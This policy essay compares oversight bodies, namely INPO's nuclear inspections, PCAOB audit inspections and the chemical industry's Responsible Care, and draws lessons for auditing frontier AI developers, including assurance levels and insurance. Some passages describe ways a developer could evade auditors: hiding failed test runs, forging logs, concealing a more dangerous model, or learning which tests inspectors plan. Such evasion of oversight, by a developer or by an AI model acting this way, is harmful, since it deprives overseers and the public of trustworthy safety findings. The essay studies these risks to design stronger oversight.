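An evaluator's signature on a safety report means little if the evaluator saw only what the company chose to show, or expects to lose a client by reporting bad news. American nuclear operators address this by inspecting each other through a body they all fund. Publicly traded companies instead each hire an outside auditor, and a separate board now inspects the auditors.

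### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators had at first made the same mistake. Nobody had made sure that other plants learned from it. By the end of 1979 nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread such lessons.

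Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which is far larger than the Frontier Model Forum. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the latest periodic safety report from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes INPO's account of its own work. It puts INPO's budget at about $110 million a year, or more than $1 million per reactor, mostly from dues that depend on how many plants and reactors a member has. About 375 people work at INPO, some of them on loan from members for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

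### From preparation to rating

INPO's inspectors know a lot about a plant before they arrive. Members send INPO operating data every month and must report the most urgent events within six working days. An INPO employee follows about six plants and looks for early signs of decline. Before a visit, inspectors also watch the staff during a busy period, such as a shutdown for refuelling.

Each plant has a major visit about every two years. Full reviews, which have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, alternate with visits by teams whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. The inspectors follow maintenance crews, check whether the plant has fixed earlier problems, and put control-room crews through emergencies in a simulator. Bradshaw (2021), a union official, described a two-week visit to one plant by 20 evaluators, who found five strengths and two areas for improvement. *New INPO evaluation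 process pilots at Prairie Island* (USA Communications, 2019) describes INPO's trial of a new format at the Minnesota plant. The team spent a week at the plant and a second week drafting its report in Atlanta, and a smaller team then went back to check the findings.

After an inspection, INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive, often with the team's subjective impressions, and scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Its standards exceed legal requirements, so a plant can obey every federal rule and still score poorly.

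An AI safety inspectorate could prepare for visits by having its inspectors read a developer's test logs every month, so that they would know which engineers to question. If they only arrived once a year with a checklist, they would mostly see what the developer had prepared for them.

### Chief executives, insurers and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a plant or shut it down. If a plant's managers don't fix a problem, INPO goes to the chief executive and then to the board of directors. As a last resort it can suspend the utility's membership.

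Much of the pressure comes from other utilities. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes closed annual meetings at which chief executives learned how INPO had rated each plant. Those with the best plants got credit in front of their peers, while those with the worst had to face colleagues whose own businesses could suffer if one of those plants had an accident.

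A poor INPO rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants, so the others share the cost when one of them wrecks a reactor. They have told INPO to give NEIL its inspection reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. NEIL also expects its policyholders to belong to INPO. Since the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property insurance, leaving INPO could put a utility's licence at risk.

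The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can fine an operator or order a shutdown. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it, and if the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

A regulator with such a capable private partner may be tempted to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". More recently, NRC staff asked the commission to approve leaner inspections, partly because of a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. If the commission inspects less, oversight will depend more on INPO.

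### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave it the worst rating, 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, that standards were "unacceptably low", and later met him privately. In October 1986 the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

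Five months later the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on shift, and ordered the plant to shut down. Six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional, had told the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without success.

Pate set out this history in a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. INPO had had to argue for permission to read the company's investigation. Witnesses had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate called this an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He pointed out that plant staff had lost their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters had, and that a recent reorganisation had mostly moved the same managers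 to new posts. He wanted the company to bring in outsiders and to send copies of the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners.

Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, an anti-nuclear group. In March the board elected a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, the company announced in *PE Elects President and Top Nuclear Officer* (1988). The NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). By October the former chairman had left the board too, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

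INPO had therefore spotted the bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but criticizing it privately did not change it. Its inspectors also had little chance of catching people asleep, since staff knew when inspectors were coming. INPO's letter probably helped push out the executives, but by then the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. The letter would probably not have had the same effect on a company whose reactors were still running.

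### Did inspections make the plants safer?

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced more than 90% in recent years. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now has fewer than one. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* states that 90 of 95 reactors reached the top category in the NRC's assessment of 2025. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the other five were in the second of five categories.

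INPO gets much of the credit, but other things changed too. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners closed some of their worst plants, which raised the average. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and mergers from the late 1990s were associated with a 10% rise in reactors' operating performance, because new owners restarted them sooner after shutdowns. All the utilities joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no similar group of American plants that went without inspections.

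No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that a worse-run industry might have avoided one too. The industry came close to one in 2002. Acid leaking from the reactor at Davis-Besse had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO, the industry's self-regulator, nor the NRC, the federal regulator, had noticed. INPO began special visits to look for such leaks the following year.

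### Hostages of each other

Rees explains that proud and independent companies submitted to such inspections because a second accident anywhere could have led the public and Congress to close every reactor. Even the best-run utility's survival therefore depended on the worst-run one. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives much the same reason for INPO's founding.

Even facing a shared danger, each utility could have left the work to the others. Rees argues that INPO, whose leaders came largely from the nuclear navy, persuaded the industry to share a demanding idea of good practice. Chief executives could then shame a colleague who fell short. Rees also thinks utilities took INPO's private warnings seriously because the NRC could punish a utility that ignored them.

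This worked among utilities that mostly had local monopolies and could help each other without losing customers. Oil companies are a harder case. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, a presidential commission considered whether the oil industry should have its own INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), from the commission, concluded that oil companies would not reduce the risk enough without effective government oversight, and that the government could not do so alone. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* favored the idea of a self-policing body but noted that the oil industry had more companies, more varied technology, more trade secrets and more legal risk under competition law.

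Frontier AI has only a few developers, but they are direct rivals, and none of them would let a competitor's engineer read its training code. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would need permanent inspectors for the sensitive work and could borrow employees from member companies only for the rest. AI companies may also feel less threatened by one another's failures than nuclear operators do. A scandal at one chatbot company can send its users to another, and the companies will share the damage only if governments or customers turn against the whole industry.

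### The cost of secrecy

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports and ratings secret, and members promise not to pass them on or use them in lawsuits. Operators are more likely to admit a mistake if it won't appear in court or in a newspaper. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, partly because INPO had handed them over voluntarily and might stop if they were released.

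Because of this secrecy, people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating, and researchers cannot check whether poor ratings predict accidents or whether the inspectors have grown lenient. At Peach Bottom, secrecy also reduced pressure on the company. If the public had known about the 5 rating in January 1986, local politicians might have demanded changes more than a year before the NRC acted.

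An AI inspectorate could publish its ratings and keep interviews and technical details confidential. Companies would probably argue harder over ratings that were public, but customers and insurers could act on them.

### Accountants who reviewed each other

American accountants tried peer review too, with worse results. From 1977 their professional association ran a scheme for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, reviewers examined each firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. The largest firms each chose and paid a competitor to do the review. A Public Oversight Board supervised the scheme, but the board was funded by the profession. In 2000, when the board wanted to investigate whether firms were obeying the rules on independence, the profession's representatives refused to pay.

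In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest accounting firms, and concluded that its controls gave reasonable assurance of good work. Andersen announced this in January 2002, a month after its client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt. Enron had hidden huge debts, and Andersen had approved its accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

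Reviewers who sample a firm's audits can easily miss one disastrous case, so Deloitte wasn't necessarily careless. But no large firm had failed a review in about 25 years, which suggests that the reviewers were not very strict. They had less reason to be strict than the utilities did, because Andersen's collapse embarrassed the other firms but also gave them its clients.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

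In July 2002 Congress replaced peer review for these audits with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the SEC. The PCAOB's own staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. It is funded mainly by compulsory fees on public companies, so audit firms cannot withhold its funding as they did its predecessor's. The same law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

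In 2024 PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% the year before. These figures exaggerate the problem, because inspectors look for risky audits, and a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Phillip Lamoreaux found better evidence that inspections help by comparing foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whose governments blocked PCAOB inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls.

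Audit firms have also tried to cheat. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then went back over those audits. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle the case. An AI developer would have a similar reason to find out which practice networks an inspector planned to use.

The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. It publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them within a year, which gives firms a reason to act quickly.

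Politicians have since weakened the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision dropped out of the bill in the Senate. The SEC then replaced the board's leadership and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%. Government backing made the board independent of the accounting firms but also let a new administration shrink it.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

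Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, a conflict of interest that Congress left in place. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested an alternative. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

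Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories in that group cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one helped. It is also easier to measure smoke a second time than to repeat a test on an AI model that has since changed. But the method would not be difficult to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign each developer an auditor paid from it.

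### A design for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends urgent work on payment methods like this one. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing jobs and jobs at developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only staff use, the security of its secrets and the way executives make safety decisions. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can trust the result:

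- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. In the invented network test, they might test a model that the developer supplied and take its word that this was the model its staff used.
- At level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They might read the logs of every run, so the developer could not easily hide two failed tests and report a third.
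- Level 3 would require still less trust in the company. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- At level 4, also not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception, such as forged logs or a second, more dangerous model that nobody had mentioned.

An audit can be out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Automatic monitoring would check for such changes between full audits.

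Auditors also need good records, because they cannot check a test run months earlier if nobody kept the logs. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but the safeguards they suggest would also restrict their employers.

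The overseer's main penalty, banning an auditor, could be hard to use. If only three or four organisations can audit a frontier model, a ban on one might leave some developers without an auditor. Accounting has had this problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large firms. An AI overseer would also need milder penalties, such as fines or bans on individuals.

### Illinois and the White House accord

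Illinois's frontier AI law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. There may not be enough auditors to do this. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the profession needed to carry out the audits does not exist.

The objection is fair, but a legal duty may be the quickest way to create the profession, since few people will train to do audits that no company has to buy. The danger is that companies will hire whoever is available and weak first audits will become the norm. The PCAOB began limited inspections within about a year of its creation, but the accountants it inspected already had exams, licences and written auditing standards.

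The White House accord requires signatories to hire auditors by 31 December but does not specify who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now checking, or leave the biggest risks out of the auditor's instructions. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Auditors would also need to understand how models behave under attack and how to examine a company's controls and evidence.

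Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and strict qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. An executive at another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and says openly that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

Critics who don't sell audits have related worries. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The audit firms' complaint is therefore sound even though it suits their business, but someone else should set the qualifications for auditors. A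 rule that favoured experience with ordinary security audits, for example, would suit Schellman and might exclude researchers who know much more about dangerous models.

### Regulation by insurance

An auditor who misses a danger may lose some reputation, but an insurer has to pay for the damage. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurance makes companies safer. Insurance can also make companies careless because someone else bears part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, but the company did not fund the article.

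Insurance helps a lot only if companies would take too little care without it, which is probably true of frontier AI developers. They are racing each other, and some could not pay for a catastrophe. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can lose only the $20 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the rest. Trout thinks insurers can help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders.

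The developer must also be legally responsible for the damage. NEIL is a misleading comparison here because it insures utilities against damage to their own plants, which they would want to avoid in any case. An AI attack on a hospital would mostly hurt the hospital, not the developer. If the hospital could not prove that the developer was at fault, the developer's insurer would owe nothing and would have little reason to inspect. Trout therefore finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party responsible without proof of fault. American nuclear law comes close to this. Unlike AI developers, reactor owners are also legally required to share the cost of a very large accident, up to about $166 million per reactor, so each has a direct financial stake in the others' safety.

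The insurer also needs access and the will to inspect. Insurers that compete for customers may lower their prices and ask fewer questions. Trout cites sceptics who found that some insurers underpriced risks to win business, settled for box-ticking, or even encouraged customers to hide information that could be used against them in court. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual. It could refuse to cover a developer that had not run the network test, and the developer could not buy cover elsewhere. No such insurer exists, and Trout does not expect one to appear unless the law requires developers to buy this cover.

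The insurer must also be able to judge the risk. It has no past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurance may still be possible, since insurers began covering nuclear reactors in the 1950s with very little history to go on. But an insurer that has to guess the price needs good inspections even more, and AI inspection is still at an early stage.

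Finally, the insurer must be able to pay. Suppose a policy covers at most $10 billion, and a new safeguard would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the insurer, so the insurer will not insist on it if it costs $200 million. No payment would be possible after a disaster that killed most people, so an insurer would have almost no extra reason to prevent one.

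AI clearly meets the first of these conditions. It could meet the next two if legislators changed the rules on liability and required insurance. Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes and not letting a developer insure itself through a company it owns. Ordinary insurers could cover the smaller risks.

A mutual would still have a conflict of interest. Six developers would be both its owners and its only customers, so it could face pressure to set easy conditions, as could a standards body controlled by the same six. Its advantage over the standards body is that every member would share the bill if one had a serious accident. Public representatives on its board, and a regulator with the right to read its inspection reports, would make it harder for members to agree to ignore safety problems.

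## Why members comply, and why some only appear to

A company that cares only about money will obey a private rule if breaking it would cost at least as much, on average, as obeying it:

$$p \times (F + M) \geq c$$

Here p is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the fine, M is the value of the membership the company loses if the body expels it, and c is the cost of complying.

Suppose the invented network test costs a developer $20 million, inspectors would catch a skipped test one time in five, and the fine is $1 million. To deter the developer from skipping the test, the fine and the value of membership must total at least $100 million, so membership must be worth at least $99 million. Doubling the fine would lower that figure only to $98 million. With the fine still at $1 million, it would fall to $39 million if inspectors caught half of all skipped tests and to $24 million if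 they caught four in five.

A private body can rarely fine a member more than the membership is worth, because the member can usually resign instead of paying. This limits how far the body can use large fines to make up for poor detection.

Members also have to believe that the body would expel them. If a developer expects expulsion in only one of every ten cases that inspectors detect, it will count only a tenth of M. With a membership worth $99 million, skipping the test then costs about $2.2 million on average, far less than running the test. If the body would never expel anyone, even a developer certain to be caught would lose only the $1 million fine.

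M also depends on how far ahead a company looks. A membership that brings in $10 million a year indefinitely is worth about $100 million today if the company discounts future income by 10% a year. A company that thinks the next two years will determine who wins the market may count only those two years and value the same membership at $20 million at most.

The formula leaves out other motives for complying. Managers may agree with a rule or be ashamed to break it in front of their peers, and some safety work pays for itself. The chemical industry's experience is a long test of whether such motives can replace penalties.

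### Free riding and adverse selection

Careful and careless companies partly share a reputation, because outsiders can't easily tell them apart. A careful company can publish its own record, but Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the figures mean little if its competitors publish nothing. Activists may even target the company because it has given them something to examine.

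Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and each can spend $20 million on safety. Each company that does so improves the industry's reputation, which is worth $5 million to every company, or $50 million in total. If all ten spend the money, each receives $50 million in benefits, for a net gain of $30 million. But a company that spends nothing while the other nine spend gains $45 million, so it does better by free riding. If every company reasons this way, none of them spends the money and they all miss out on the $30 million.

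A very large company might pay even if no other company did. If it received half of each $50 million improvement, it would get back $25 million for the $20 million it spent. King and Lenox suggest in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the chemical company Du Pont was in a similar position.

A programme may also attract companies that want to hide something, which is adverse selection. After an accident, a member with a badly run plant can tell a court that it followed accepted industry practice. The companies most likely to need this defence have the most reason to join, and they will if nobody checks them first. Once they have that protection, they may spend less on safety, which is a form of moral hazard.

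Dirty companies have the most to improve, so it is fine for them to join a programme that makes them cleaner. Their membership does harm when outsiders treat it as proof of good conduct and stop asking questions.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Investors marked down other chemical companies too, according to Lenox. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash finds that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

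The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made every member adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

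Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes when King and Lenox wrote.

Responsible Care therefore had almost no way to detect violations, no fines and no believable threat of expulsion. It relied on peer pressure, shared values and advice, which members exchanged at thousands of meetings a year. If members had still cut pollution faster than other companies, this would have been good evidence that self-regulation can work without penalties.

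### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others in the same industry, adjusting for size.

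Members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, as one would expect if they joined to protect a shared reputation. They also polluted more than comparable companies and operated in dirtier branches of the industry. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly.

The members' higher pollution doesn't prove that dirty companies joined in order to hide, though it looks like adverse selection. Most early members had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or clean ones leaving. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse.

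It is also hard to tell whether membership slowed companies' improvement, because members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But this method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them.

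The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. Lenox told a student newspaper that the main reasons were public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme had a benefit that would not show up in a comparison of members with non-members.

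In 2003 Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes. They found signs of adverse selection where associations had no explicit penalties, but cleaner companies tended to join where the association was willing to expel members. This fits the theory, but the four programmes were in different industries and varied in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the penalties caused the difference.

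In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They used the fact that when a company joins, all its plants become members, whatever their local conditions. If local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more willing to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones owned by non-members gives a better estimate of membership's effect.

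This method fails if something Dow learns in New Jersey also helps it run the Louisiana plant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also predicted membership from whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care. That predictor is more doubtful, because long-standing members may pollute more or less for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

The early version covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Its main estimate of Responsible Care's effect on pollution per employee ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase and could not be distinguished from zero. The published version covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable ones. The difference between the versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither found that the program reduced pollution on average.

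The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that membership prevented only 0.66 per 100 plants.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and is hard to hide, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on neighbours who may never find out where it came from.

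### Did outside certification help?

Responsible Care's first checks on its members were weak. From 1996, people from other companies in the industry reviewed each member's management systems, but they did not audit emissions or look for breaches of the law. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that campaigners telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

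The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Accredited auditors had to examine each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. King credits the research with a part in improving the programme, citing a federal government report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested whether certification reduced emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. They found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li and colleagues used a similar method to study accidents at 1,460 facilities and found no significant effect either.

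Comparing changes in this way removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend that affected all chemical plants equally. But the association approved certification in 2002, so members may have improved while preparing for it, and the comparison would then understate the benefit. The studies also can't rule out a small effect. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, reported a reduction that does not appear in the final version.

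Certification may have achieved little because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, not whether it polluted less. According to the 2013 draft, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

Another possible reason follows from the compliance formula, which multiplies the chance of detection, p, by the penalty. Certification raised p, but a member that expects neither a fine nor expulsion has no financial reason to change, even if detection is certain.

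King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties, as the nuclear industry's federal regulator could. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no real penalties, and research shows that it did little about pollution. Nobody knows whether such penalties would have worked, because the industry association never introduced them.

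### When the government threatens to step in

Fear of government enforcement might persuade members to punish each other when they otherwise wouldn't. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model of a self-regulator that polices fraud among its members, such as stockbrokers.

Suppose an investment returns either $20 or $200, and only the broker knows which. A broker who receives $200 could report $20 and keep the other $180. The self-regulator can discourage this by investigating low reports and taking everything from brokers who lied. Clients can also pay a bonus for reporting $200, large enough that lying isn't worthwhile.

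The less the self-regulator investigates, the larger the bonus has to be. If it investigates 70% of low reports, a liar keeps the $180 only 30% of the time, so a $54 bonus is enough for a broker who is indifferent to risk. If it investigates only 10%, the bonus has to be $162. A self-regulator that wants its members to prosper will therefore investigate less than clients would like. Clients lose money even if no broker cheats, because they have to pay such large bonuses for honest reports.

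Now suppose the government can investigate too, but at a higher cost than the self-regulator. Clients bear that cost, so some take their money elsewhere, which also hurts the brokers. The self-regulator can avoid this by investigating just enough that the government sees no reason to add investigations of its own.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In one version, a self-regulator that investigates 32% of low reports earns 17 points if the government does nothing. But the government can help clients by adding its own investigations, which reduces the self-regulator's earnings to 10. If the self-regulator investigates 67% of low reports, the government stays out and the self-regulator earns 11. The experimental results supported the model's predictions.

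The result depends on several assumptions:

- The self-regulator tries to make its members as well off as possible.
- An investigation reveals whether a broker lied, and a penalty follows.
- The government can investigate for itself, and it decides whether to do so after seeing how strict the self-regulator is.
- The government acts in the clients' interest.
- Fraud harms only the clients, who can take their money elsewhere.

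The threat of government intervention makes the self-regulator only as strict as the government would have been on its own. If government investigations are slow and expensive, the government would carry out fewer of them, so the self-regulator can be less strict. A government that promises in advance not to intervene gives the self-regulator no reason to be stricter.

President Trump came close to making such a promise when he announced the White House accord, and Congress has not passed a law that would let a federal agency take over the companies' checks. California and the European Union can fine developers, so the threat remains, but neither has much experience investigating frontier models. Governments would make private rules stricter by hiring people who could run the network test themselves, even if they rarely had to.

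### What is different about frontier AI

Having only a few developers reduces free riding, but perhaps not enough. In the example of ten companies, each got back $5 million of the $20 million it spent. With two companies, each would get back $25 million and would pay even if the other did not. With six, the number that signed the White House accord, each would get back only about $8 million and would still be tempted to leave the work to the others. They could at least notice more easily who was not contributing.

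The threat of expulsion is also less credible when a body has few members. Responsible Care had about 160 member companies in 1996 and could easily have lost one. If a body of six developers expelled OpenAI, it would lose perhaps a sixth of its income, a lot of expertise and its influence over one of the companies it most needed to control. It could more credibly threaten to take away a member's vote or its right to advertise its membership, but these are worth much less than M.

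The advantage of releasing a model first makes compliance far more expensive. Suppose the network test delays a new model by two weeks and costs the developer $200 million in lost sales, less than half of OpenAI's average two-week revenue in 2025. With the original one-in-five chance of detection and $1 million fine, membership would have to be worth at least $999 million for compliance to make financial sense. Even if inspectors caught four out of five skipped tests, it would have to be worth $249 million.

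A large public fine helps but may not be enough to make a company comply. If OpenAI had no membership to lose, the European Union's maximum fine for it, about $390 million, would outweigh a delay that cost it $200 million only if the chance of paying the fine were above 51%.

Developers still have a reason to avoid the delay when their rivals obey the rule, because one that secretly skips the test gains two weeks on all the others. A developer that expects one breakthrough to decide the race will also care little about the benefits of membership in ten years' time.

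Harm to outsiders is another disadvantage, since a developer's customers have little reason to demand protection for strangers. They might even prefer a body with lax rules, because they would get new AI models sooner. The government protects clients in the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, but an AI regulator would have to protect people who had never dealt with the developer.

Such harm can still put pressure on a developer if it is visible and outsiders can trace it, as with the attack on Hugging Face. Developers have less to fear from harm that takes years to appear or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

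Penalties cannot undo irreversible harm. An inspector who catches 80% of skipped tests a year late might deter most companies, but one of the others could already have caused a disaster. For the most dangerous models, someone outside the company would have to confirm the test results before the developer put the model into use.

Adverse selection would be less of a concern than it was in chemicals if the body checked its members properly. A body for frontier AI needs the companies with the most dangerous models to join, whatever their motives. But membership could reassure customers and legislators before anyone had inspected the member. The body could reduce this risk by forbidding new members to advertise their membership until they passed an outside inspection.

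Some developers will never join. They pay none of the costs, so every strict rule gives them an advantage over members, and they can cause accidents that damage the members' reputation. Some may still control their own behaviour, and Lenox calls such firms "loners" to distinguish them from free riders. Non-members can also come under pressure to improve, as may have happened in the chemical industry. An American start-up that wants to sell to the government might adopt the network test for this reason.

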